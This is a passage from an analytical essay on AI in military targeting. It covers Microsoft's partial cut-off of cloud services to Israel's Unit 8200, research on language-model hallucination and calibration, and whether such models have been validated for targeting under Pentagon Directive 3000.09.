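Nobody has publicly traced a death to a mistake by a commercial model. AP came closest to testing such a link when it examined a November 2023 strike in southern Lebanon that killed three girls and their grandmother in a car. A source with knowledge of the strike confirmed it was a mistake. An intelligence officer thought AI had likely pinpointed a house, and that the error could have come from old information about the house or from hitting the wrong car. The military denied using AI in the strike itself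 but would not say whether AI had helped select the target. Sources told AP that such errors are extremely hard to attribute because analysts combine AI with so much other intelligence.

### From "no evidence" to a partial cut-off

Microsoft declined to comment for the AP story. In May 2025 it announced that an internal review and an outside firm, after interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents, had found no evidence that anyone had used its Azure and AI technologies to target or harm people in Gaza (Microsoft 2025). The company confirmed that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation. But it acknowledged that it could not see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds, so the review could not rule out harmful uses there.

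The August investigation led Microsoft to hire the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The Israeli military responded to the article by stating that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. That statement is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft had already confirmed in May and what its president announced the next month. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled specified storage and AI services for one unit.

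Smith based the decision on Microsoft's ban on using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians and made no finding about airstrikes. The cut-off therefore supports the reporting on surveillance but is not evidence for or against the three sources' claim about targeting.

Microsoft continued to provide many other services, including cybersecurity work and licences for Windows and Office. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the decision but asked Microsoft to investigate all its contracts with Israel. The archive apparently survived. The Guardian's sources said that Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon's cloud, and The Decoder reports that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands after the August investigation.

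Employees had been protesting for more than a year by then. Google fired about 50 workers in April 2024 over a sit-in against the war, saying they had disrupted work and made colleagues feel unsafe. That October, Microsoft fired two employees who had helped organise an unauthorised vigil for Palestinians. One of them, Hossam Nasr, works with No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign to end the company's sales to the Israeli military. In May 2025, a Microsoft engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference. In July, 60 investors asked for a review of how the company monitors customers' misuse of its AI. Together they held $80 million in shares of a company worth more than $3 trillion.

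Microsoft cut off the services seven weeks after the August investigation. The protests and the investors' letter probably added to the pressure, but the leaked documents seem to have been decisive. Some of the 11 sources came from Microsoft, so employees may have had more effect by talking to reporters than by protesting.

### Developments in 2026

In May 2026 Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, left after an internal investigation. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, as summarised by The Decoder, the company wanted to know whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Several managers responsible for governance reportedly left as well. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the inquiry also examined whether employees in Tel Aviv had felt torn between the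 company and the military.

Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June, leaves the September findings unchanged and confirms that neither the company nor its lawyers opened any of the ministry's files. It does not mention the departures. Microsoft promises stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, a review of how it handles employees' foreign security clearances, and an anonymous channel for concerns. It also states that it supplies the defence ministry with AI services "including language translation", the step where the mistake in the cousins' case began.

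The ministry reportedly wants to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026, and has already moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google. The digital rights group EFF complained after the September cut-off that neither company had substantively answered its questions about their services to Israel. Part of the work has therefore moved from Microsoft, which investigated incompletely, to companies that have disclosed less.

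The dispute continued in December. Zazoom's *Microsoft agevola la sorveglianza di Israele sui palestinesi* (2026) reports that two NGOs asked the Dutch privacy regulator to investigate Microsoft over the surveillance. On 7 December, the evening before Microsoft's annual meeting, a coalition of rights groups sent the company a second warning. According to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), the coalition wants the full findings and an independent investigation of every Israeli government contract that may contribute to violations.

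### What a supplier owes when it cannot see

Microsoft's main defence is that it respects its customers' privacy and doesn't read their data. This is a serious reason, because hospitals, newspapers and law firms rent the same kind of cloud, and few of them would want a supplier that opened their files whenever someone made an accusation. The services are also general-purpose. A translation tool can help find a hostage as well as a target, and people don't generally hold a company that sells word processors responsible for every order typed on one.

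But a supplier can know a good deal about a customer's work without reading its files. Some of the subscriptions had "8200" in their names. About two weeks after the Hamas attack, Microsoft received a support request from that unit's base to delay maintenance because downtime could affect "life-saving systems". Microsoft's engineers had worked with the unit daily in 2022. One intelligence source said that executives at the Israeli subsidiary weren't told exactly what the project was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out" when a spy agency needs more room for audio files.

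Microsoft says that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that it did not know about the surveillance, and that Nadella attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. Headquarters may not have known. But the second review found its evidence in the company's own accounts, documents and emails, most of which Microsoft presumably had when it reported in May that it had found nothing. Smith thanked the Guardian for information the company could not have obtained itself, so the records may have made sense only after reporters explained what to look for. Even if so, the company could have asked the unit what it was storing.

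Some suppliers go further and build services they cannot inspect. Emaan Haseem, a software engineer whom Google fired over the sit-in, told AP that she had helped test a "sovereign cloud", a system so separate that Google could not track the data in it. She later learned from the press that Google was building one for Israel, and came to see the design as a way of not having to care how clients used it. Google did not answer AP's questions about this. Intelligence agencies have good reasons to demand such secrecy, but a company that agrees to it cannot check later how its service is used, so it has to do more checking before it signs.

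The UN's guiding principles on business and human rights distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through products or customers, and Microsoft's own policy uses the same terms. A company can be directly linked to a harm without seeing or intending it, and is then expected to investigate and use what influence it has. Open MIC's *Microsoft’s 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* criticised the assessors of an earlier Microsoft review for ignoring guidance on how this applies to the end use of technology. Access Now argues that supplying these services could make Microsoft civilly and criminally liable for complicity, and that UN officials, campaigners and the company's own workers have repeatedly warned it of this. Ignorance was a plausible moral excuse in 2022, but these warnings make it much less plausible now, whether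 or not a court would find Microsoft liable.

The effect of withdrawing the services is less clear. The unit seems to have found another cloud, and one source said that buying its own servers would have been significantly cheaper than using Azure. Cutting off the services may therefore have protected few people, or none. This is a reason not to expect much from one company's refusal, but the availability of alternatives doesn't excuse a company for supplying the service.

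OpenAI refused Unit 8200 direct access to its models and says it has no partnership with the Israeli military, but the military bought the models through Microsoft. OpenAI presumably knew even less than Microsoft about how they were used. Unlike cloud storage, a translation model may return something the speaker never said. If it confuses a payment with a launcher grip, the developer who could correct the mistake never sees it, and a secret agency has little reason to report it. Sayedoff's remark about dialects shows that the army had found existing models inadequate for everyday Palestinian speech. Models may have improved since then, but a supplier that cannot see the calls cannot know whether its model is good enough to translate them. At a minimum, it could test the model on the dialects concerned, or require an Arabic speaker to listen to the recording before any translation goes into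 a target file.

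## Fabricated facts and unreliable confidence

An Arabic speaker could catch the mistranslated "payment" by listening to the recording. A fabrication is harder to catch because it has no source to check. If a language model writes that a mill owner belongs to an armed group, and no record supports the claim, an analyst can search all day for the source and never be sure that it doesn't exist.

### Why models write fluent falsehoods

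Pre-training teaches a model to give high probability to text that resembles its training data, and false sentences can resemble that data as closely as true ones. For example, "the mill belongs to Karim" and "the mill belongs to Samir" are equally good English. If neither claim appeared in the training data, the model has no basis for choosing between them, but it may well produce one of the names if someone asks who owns the mill.

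In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

They also prove that pre-training should be expected to produce such errors. A model's own probabilities can be used to sort true statements from false ones. If the model does this badly on an even mix of the two, it must also generate falsehoods, at a rate of at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes. (The exact bound subtracts two terms, both small for facts like birthdays.) For facts that follow no pattern, the rate depends on how many of them appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays do, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's method of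 estimating how much a sample has missed from the share of things seen in it only once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of the result.

Fabrication isn't inevitable after that. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise prints "I don't know" never fabricates, and developers could train models to behave more like it. But the tests developers compete on mostly reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a one in ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing.

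OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its 2025 models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent, so a leaderboard that counted only right answers would put o4-mini ahead. But o4-mini got 75 per cent wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got only 26 per cent wrong because it declined to answer about half the questions.

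### Why war zones are a bad case

Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears in so many documents. They are more likely to make mistakes about the owner of a small-town flour mill, who may appear in one local notice or none. Arabic names can also be spelled several ways in Latin letters, so a model can split one man into two or merge two cousins into one. Facts in a war also go out of date quickly, and training data can't show that a family moved into an outbuilding last Sunday.

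In systems like Maven, software feeds the model records that can supply some of these facts, but the records have gaps too. If they show that two lorries stopped at the mill but not what they carried, and the report form has a line for cargo, the model will probably name a cargo anyway, because that is the most likely text for that line.

The wording of a question also affects how often models fabricate. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked small open models about terms and entities that do not exist. The models made something up 33 per cent of the time when asked what the thing meant, but 16 per cent when asked whether it existed. *HalluScore* (2026), a set of Arabic questions designed to provoke fabrication, found that false premises misled every model it tested. Claude Sonnet fabricated facts in 36 per cent of its answers and OpenAI's o3 in more than 80 per cent. So an analyst who asks "what is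 the group storing in the mill?" is more likely to get a fabricated answer than one who asks whether any record shows that the group stores something there.

### Calibration

Fabrication would do less harm if a model's stated confidence showed which sentences to doubt. A system is *calibrated* if, of the statements to which it gives 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent are true. Researchers often measure the shortfall by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by stated confidence and compute

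ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |conf_b − acc_b|

where n is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, conf_b the average confidence in that bin, and acc_b the share of its answers that were right. A perfectly calibrated system scores zero. Here is an invented example with 100 statements.

| Stated confidence | Statements | True | Share true | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
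| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| All | 100 | 73 | 73% | | **0.105** |

The largest gap is in the 95 per cent row, where a busy officer is least likely to check.

A low ECE can also mislead. If this system had attached 73 per cent confidence to every statement, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not help the officer identify the 27 false statements. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore separates calibration from discrimination, the ability to give true answers higher confidence than false ones. Discrimination matters at least as much as calibration in targeting.

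ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. GPT-5 at its standard setting had an ECE of 0.067 and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 0.069. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.344: it put most of its answers either near 25 per cent, the level of pure chance, or above 80 per cent, and only 55 per cent were right. All fifteen models predate the current generation.

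One question was about the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026, which is much like asking about a building in a war zone. The models mostly gave 25 per cent on questions of this kind, as they should when guessing. But they had been told to give a probability and that 25 meant a random guess. A model writing a paragraph about the mill gets no such reminder unless someone builds it into the system.

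Developers may be able to make a model's stated confidence more reliable. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models carry an internal signal that tracks their accuracy well, but their stated confidence is almost unrelated to that signal. Adjusting the output to match the signal substantially reduced the calibration error. This requires access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of closed commercial models usually lack, so an army using such a model would usually have to ask the supplier to make the adjustment.

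### What recent tests found

Published fabrication rates depend heavily on the denominator. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that Artificial Analysis revised in October 2026, calculates the rate only from questions the model failed to answer correctly. The rate is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68 per cent, but before the revision Artificial Analysis (2026) put its fabrication rate at 72.6 per cent.

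Most of Fable 5.1's answers are still correct. The company also publishes a net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones. Fable 5.1's net score of 46, combined with its fabrication rate, implies about 68 right and 22 wrong answers per hundred questions. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, has a net score of 54 and a fabrication rate of 11 per cent, which imply about 59 right and 5 wrong. Carbon gets fewer answers right than Fable 5.1 but is much safer for a target file, because it usually leaves a blank when it can't answer correctly, and an analyst who sees a blank knows to go and look.

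Developers' figures can also change. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the web page first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, then 2 per cent about two hours later. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found the change in archived copies of the page. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate.

Fabrication is much more common on harder questions. With web browsing switched on, five of OpenAI's 2025 models fabricated between 0.6 and 5.7 per cent of the time on three tests of longer factual answers. But in *HalluHard* (2026), which used 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, even Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated in about 30 per cent of cases with web search and 60 per cent without it. Errors became more common later in a conversation as the model built on its own earlier mistakes.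 An analyst who questions an assistant about the mill for an hour faces the same risk.

Test results for translation are more encouraging than Unit 8200's complaint about dialects would suggest. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, tested 16 varieties of Arabic, including Palestinian and Iraqi, and found that most models translated them into English well, though many did poorly when translating from English. However, the test sentences were written text rather than phone calls, and the models were smaller than today's best. The scores into English also measure how closely a translation's wording matches a reference, so a translation that turned "payment" into "grip" and got everything else right would lose very little.

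Models do worse on dialects with less training text. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), human annotators found invented or inconsistent content in roughly 13 to 17 per cent of translations between Bangla and Sylheti, which is spoken in Bangladesh and north-east India.

The nearest thing to a test of AI-written intelligence summaries comes from disaster relief. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, had DeepSeek models write situation reports, the bulletins that relief agencies use to coordinate their work. The models worked from up to 400 social-media posts for each day of a disaster. For Cyclone Idai, the best machine reports covered about as many of the expected topics as professional ones. But across three disasters, the machine reports contained only 5 to 11 per cent of the figures in the same day's official reports,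 mainly because few of those figures were in the posts.

Between 85 and 90 per cent of the numbers the models gave appeared in the posts, so outright invention was not the main problem. The rest could be sums, rounded figures or fabrications. Kumar also found that machine reports were worse at stating who had issued the information and when. When there is something under every heading, readers have little reason to suspect how much is missing.

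The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes a test in which models drafted reports on cyberattacks. None wrote reports that analysts would accept on complex questions of who was responsible. Preparing a target file also requires determining who did what, usually from fragmentary evidence.

### Forty claims in a target file

Suppose, for illustration, that a target file contains 40 claims, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 per cent. If each claim had a 0.2 per cent chance of being wrong, it would be about 8 per cent, and if each had a 5 per cent chance, about 87 per cent.

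Errors in a real file are rarely independent. In the extreme case, all 40 claims derive from one translated call, as the four documents about launch tubes did, so they are either all right or all wrong. The chance that the file contains any error then falls to 1 per cent, but an error makes every claim in it false. The expected number of wrong claims is 0.4 whether or not the errors are independent.

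Many errors also make no difference to the decision. An error about the colour of the mill's gate is harmless unless the pilot is using the gate to find the building. If the case for the strike depends on only five of the claims, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 per cent. Some files with such an error might still describe lawful targets.

### A lawful target and an invented reason

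Suppose the model writes that witnesses saw men carrying rockets into the mill, though no witness said so. An officer approves the strike partly because of this invented testimony, and the group turns out to have been assembling rockets there.

People who object to fabrication should hold that the decision was still unjustified, because finding rockets in the rubble doesn't change the evidence the attacker had when the bomb fell. An attacker needs good reason to believe that a target is lawful, and a statement can provide one only if it would have been less likely to appear had the mill been empty. A statement S multiplies the odds that the target is lawful (L) by P(S | L) / P(S | not L). For a pure fabrication this ratio is 1, because the model would have been just as likely to write the sentence about an empty mill. Someone who knew where the sentence came from, and thought the odds were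 even before reading it, should therefore think they are even afterwards.

The claim is that the attacker killed without adequate grounds and exposed everyone else in and around the mill to a risk that nothing in the file justified. It doesn't imply that the strike wronged the men who were building rockets, since they may have been liable to attack whatever the officer believed. One invented sentence also doesn't invalidate a file that is otherwise sufficient. If a drone had filmed the rockets, an officer could delete the sentence about the witnesses and the remaining evidence would still justify the strike. Rereading the file without the invented sentence is a good way to test how much it mattered.

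Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues more broadly that "AI outputs are not facts; they're predictions." That is true, but it doesn't by itself show that people shouldn't rely on them. A good weather forecast is a prediction and an excellent reason to carry an umbrella. A model's output can also be a good reason to act if the system is usually right when it produces that kind of output.

The objection faces a more serious difficulty because the officer doesn't know that the sentence is fabricated. If the system is right about witness reports 95% of the time, the officer may be justified in believing this one, like the police officer whom the prankster fooled.

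But somebody must first have measured that 95 per cent on witness reports from this war, or on similar reports. A rate measured on general-knowledge questions doesn't carry over to them. Without such a measurement, the officer is trusting the system because it writes fluently, and the army had no good reason to put the sentence in the file as evidence.

### "Analysts make mistakes too"

AI models fabricate facts, but people do too. An Iraqi informer known as Curveball made up mobile weapons laboratories, and American officials cited them when they argued for the 2003 invasion. People are also not always better judges of their own confidence. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had an expected calibration error of 0.053, slightly better than the best model's, but answered fewer questions correctly than most of the leading models.

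The reply is relevant to whether an army should use the model or an analyst. It doesn't justify relying on the invented sentence, because a witness made up by an analyst gives no more justification than one made up by a model. A commander can also ask an analyst how they know something, and an analyst who invents sources risks dismissal, whereas a model can answer the same question with another fabrication. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* found no paper that had measured whether files written with a model's help lead to better decisions overall, so that question is still open.

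### Search, source links and abstention

Küsters and Conradie think that overconfident output is often manageable through good system design, and there is decent evidence for that.

Retrieval, which feeds the model relevant records, can greatly reduce hallucination, and in *HalluHard* web search halved the rate. Most of the remaining errors are harder to fix because the model cites a real source that doesn't support the claim. Kalai and colleagues add that a model whose training rewarded guessing may still guess when a search finds nothing useful. Retrieval also returns mistranslated calls just as it returns correct ones, and it can return text that an enemy planted.

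Source links let a reader check a model's claims, but the links can be fabricated too. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3 to 13 per cent of the web addresses cited by commercial systems were fabricated. An army can largely prevent this in its own database, since ordinary software can confirm that a record number exists. Checking that the record supports the claim is harder. The same paper cites an earlier test in which the cited page supported the claim 78 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the system. Even at 94 per cent, a file with 40 linked claims would contain, on average, two or three whose sources didn't support them.

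Somebody therefore has to open the links. At two minutes each, checking 40 links would take 80 minutes. The Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on a name would not have had time to check even one. Checking only the five claims that matter would take ten minutes, which seems reasonable for a planned strike. But even if a record supports the model's claim, the record itself may be false. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that no current benchmark tests the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

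The most direct remedy is to have the model abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and penalising each wrong answer by t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, an answer earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 9 points at t = 0.9 and 99 points at t = 0.99. An army could choose the threshold to suit the stakes.

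The threshold also makes the model withhold things it could have got right. In *PhantomBench*, models that declined more questions about nonexistent things also tended to decline more questions about real ones. In a target file, that could mean leaving out the rockets or the family in the outbuilding, so a blank must never count as evidence that no civilians are present. The threshold is also only as reliable as the model's estimate of p, which is least tested on obscure local facts.

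All three remedies work best on claims that a reader can check against a single record, such as the date of a phone call. They help much less with an inference like "the pattern of visits suggests that the mill is a weapons store". No passage contains that conclusion, so there is nothing to link to, and a reader can check it only by going through the visits and judging whether they support it.

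## Why these models have not been validated for targeting

An officer who reads that witnesses saw rockets at the mill may be justified in believing it, but only if someone has measured how often the system is right about such reports. Safety engineers call that work validation. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) distinguishes it from verification, which checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that the system does its job where people will use it, without unacceptable risk.

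An Israeli algorithm that they discuss estimated how many civilians an attack might affect by using cell-tower data to count nearby mobile phones. It may have counted phones perfectly, but it did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had none. A program like that can pass verification and still be unfit for deciding whether to bomb a house.

### What a validation needs

Validating a model requires a defined task, stated operating conditions, a tolerable failure rate, representative tests, and new tests after any change. A vehicle detector can be validated this way, at least in principle.

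Translating recorded phone calls from Gazan Arabic into Hebrew is also a defined task, and an army could test a language model on it. But analysts can type any other request into the same text box. After reading a translation, an analyst may ask what "the tubes" probably refers to, and then whether the speaker sounds like a militant. The model answers all of these requests in the same tone, even if the army tested it only on translation.

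Engineers can list the operating conditions that matter for a detector, such as height, light and weather. A language model's output also depends on the records the software retrieved, what the analyst asked earlier in the conversation, and how the analyst words the question. Nobody can list every wording an analyst might use, and in *PhantomBench*, wording alone doubled the rate of fabrication.

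It is hard to set a tolerable failure rate when people disagree about what a failure is. For example, a summary that leaves out a family in an outbuilding may contain no false sentences. Testers would have to decide in advance which omissions count as failures and how many of each kind they would accept.

Representative tests need cases in which the truth is known. A linguist can supply the correct translation of an intercepted call, but the only way to learn whether a mill was a weapons store may be to send someone inside, and a strike can destroy the evidence. Perhaps nobody will ever inspect the places that an army decided not to strike. The cases with known answers will therefore tend to be the easier ones, and a model's score on them will overstate how well it performs overall.

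Retesting is a burden for any software, but it is a greater one for a general-purpose model because every task needs its own retest. A new version can improve at legal drafting and get worse at a dialect.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.001 and *n* is 3,000, that chance is just under 5 per cent. So after 3,000 failure-free trials, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, *n* failure-free trials support an upper bound of about 3/*n* at that confidence level. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

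Engineers grade protective functions, such as a valve that must close when pressure rises, by safety integrity level. Khlaaf and Myers West give the failure rates for each level, and the last column comes from the rule.

| Safety integrity level | Failures per demand | Clean trials needed to support the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
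| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

No army appears to have said publicly which of these levels a target file should meet. The 10 per cent error rate that Israeli officers reportedly accepted from Lavender would only just qualify for level 1, the least demanding.

Running three thousand trials is feasible. If checking each case took half an hour, nine people could finish in about a month, and the Pentagon can afford to pay them. The difficulty is ensuring that the trials satisfy the formula's assumptions.

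The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Testers who are short of cases might write 100 questions about each of 30 villages. If the model gets all 100 questions about a village right when it understands the village and all 100 wrong when it doesn't, the 3,000 questions amount to only 30 independent trials. A test with no errors then supports a failure rate below 10 per cent, rather than below 0.1 per cent.

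Differences in wording between the test and the field can also invalidate the result. Suppose the testers use one standard form of question, and the model almost never fails on it. If one question in twenty in the field takes a form on which the model fails a tenth of the time, the true failure rate is at least 1 in 200, five times the limit, and the test would not have detected it.

Conditions also change after the test. People who know that an enemy is listening invent new code words, and an error-free test run doesn't show how the model will handle words that nobody was using when testers collected the calls. A new version of the model is a bigger problem because, strictly, testing has to start again. Engineers can reuse the old test cases, but developers may by then have trained the model on similar material, which would make it do better on those cases than on new calls.

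### The critique by Khlaaf and Myers West

AI developers test their models, often at great length, but Khlaaf and Myers West argue that most of this testing cannot show that a model is fit for a military task. They also argue that developers have made it sound as if it could by borrowing terms from safety engineering, a practice they call "safety revisionism".

One example is the safety case. In nuclear power or aviation, this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The threshold for "acceptably" is set externally beforehand, and the case must show that the system meets it. Some AI developers use the term for arguments that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without specifying a numerical threshold or a definite setting.

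They make a similar complaint about red-teaming, in which people probe a model for harmful outputs so that developers can train the model not to produce them. Red-teaming is closest to what engineers call stress testing, which can reveal a failure but can't measure how often it will occur in use. On general benchmarks, they point out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general.

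Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that AI companies have taken over decisions about acceptable risk, including numbers of deaths, that belong to elected bodies. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power, thought technical experts should measure risks and leave society to decide which to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life.

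The technical part of this critique is largely right. Nobody knows how to convert a score on puzzles or exam questions into an error rate on intercepted calls. General scores can help an army decide which models are worth testing, which is more than Khlaaf and Myers West seem to allow, but they fall far short of validating a model. Khlaaf and Myers West also go too far when they write that deep networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, since current models solve many problems that do not appear in it. Still, a model's success on familiar material is a poor guide to how it will perform on unfamiliar material.

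The political part of Starr's argument applies less well to war. People who live near a reactor can vote on how it is regulated, but the family at the mill can't vote in the country whose aircraft is overhead. A democracy deciding how much targeting error to accept would mostly be deciding about risks to foreigners. That may still be better than leaving the decision to a company, but it lacks the legitimacy Starr had in mind.

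Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as the threshold, because AI systems fail less predictably than people do, and in different ways. An average error rate can hide a new kind of error. But if the alternative to the model is an exhausted linguist, ruling out the comparison could keep the more dangerous option in place. The commander needs to know how often each is wrong, so someone still has to measure both.

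### Directive 3000.09 and decision support

Pentagon policy has required much of this testing since 2012. The current version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "rigorous" verification and validation and realistic operational testing, including against an enemy who adapts. Changes made after the first operational tests must undergo appropriate testing to make sure they haven't degraded critical safety features. The directive repeats the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, under which AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses. It gives no failure rate, but orders the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

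All this applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and the directive expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Whether it covers a language model in Maven therefore depends on what counts as a weapon system. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system offers some support for including Maven, since it covers systems that use autonomy for identifying potential targets, "cuing potential targets to operators", or prioritising targets. But whatever does the cuing must be part of a weapon system, and Maven is hard to describe as part of any one weapon because it serves many kinds of aircraft and missile, as well as logistics and budgeting.

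The narrower reading is probably in use. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called that a "big change", which it would not be if the directive already applied. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* likewise argues that the Pentagon should treat the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, and would need a new definition to do so. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons it reviews under the directive or how, which leaves the matter unsettled.

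The definition determines whether the directive's testing rules apply to a language model that only suggests targets. On the broad reading they would, because the rules cover semi-autonomous systems. The model would still escape the directive's best-known requirement, approval by three senior officials before development and again before fielding, because semi-autonomous systems are exempt from it. On the narrow reading, the directive requires the Pentagon to test the target recogniser in a missile, but not the model that drafted the file an officer used to choose where to send the missile.

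On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes that the memorandum also requires AI systems to be tested for security and reliability. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of a hurried update and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation" (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text, so the 2023 version still seems to be in force.

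### Legal reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I separately requires states to examine whether using a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", would be illegal. The United States is not bound by the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway, and the Department of Defense directive calls for legal review whenever the Pentagon acquires or modifies a semi-autonomous weapon system.

A targeting assistant could count as a means or method of warfare even if it isn't a weapon. But in a legal review, lawyers mainly consider whether a weapon is illegal by nature or in its normal use. A language model that can translate a phone call for a rescue would pass easily, but the review wouldn't measure how often the model mistranslates a mention of a payment as a launcher part. To judge whether the model lets a commander distinguish fighters from civilians, the lawyers would need error rates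 from tests conducted by others.

### Less testing, faster deployment

Task Force Lima was the Pentagon's first attempt to work out how to evaluate generative AI. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, it examined models' general capabilities instead of starting from traditional safety procedures. It ended in December 2024 with the creation of a unit for rapid experiments, and little is public about that unit's test methods. The Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, did not recommend commercial models for operational use, because of their security weaknesses. Congress has since required the development of a standardised framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, a requirement that Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count among the notable provisions of the 2026 defence act. Such a framework would make models easier to compare, but it could also become another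 general benchmark.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found some of its work redundant. The armed services still run their own tests, but under the directive this office oversees standards for operational testing and judges whether the weapons under its oversight have met them. The cut therefore removed staff from the body best placed to contradict a programme's own managers.

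Hegseth's AI strategy for the Pentagon, dated 9 January 2026, goes further in this direction (Department of War, 2026). It orders the AI office to arrange with vendors to make the latest models deployable "within 30 days of public release", and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement not set by statute, including those found only in Pentagon directives. Hegseth writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of the strategy's seven lead projects is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so the strategy covers targeting.

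A fair argument for speed is that a newer model may fabricate less than the one it replaces, so a rule that delays it for a year may keep a worse model in use. The strategy also requires only that fast deployment be possible, so a commander could install a new model for office work in week four and keep it away from target files until testers had finished.

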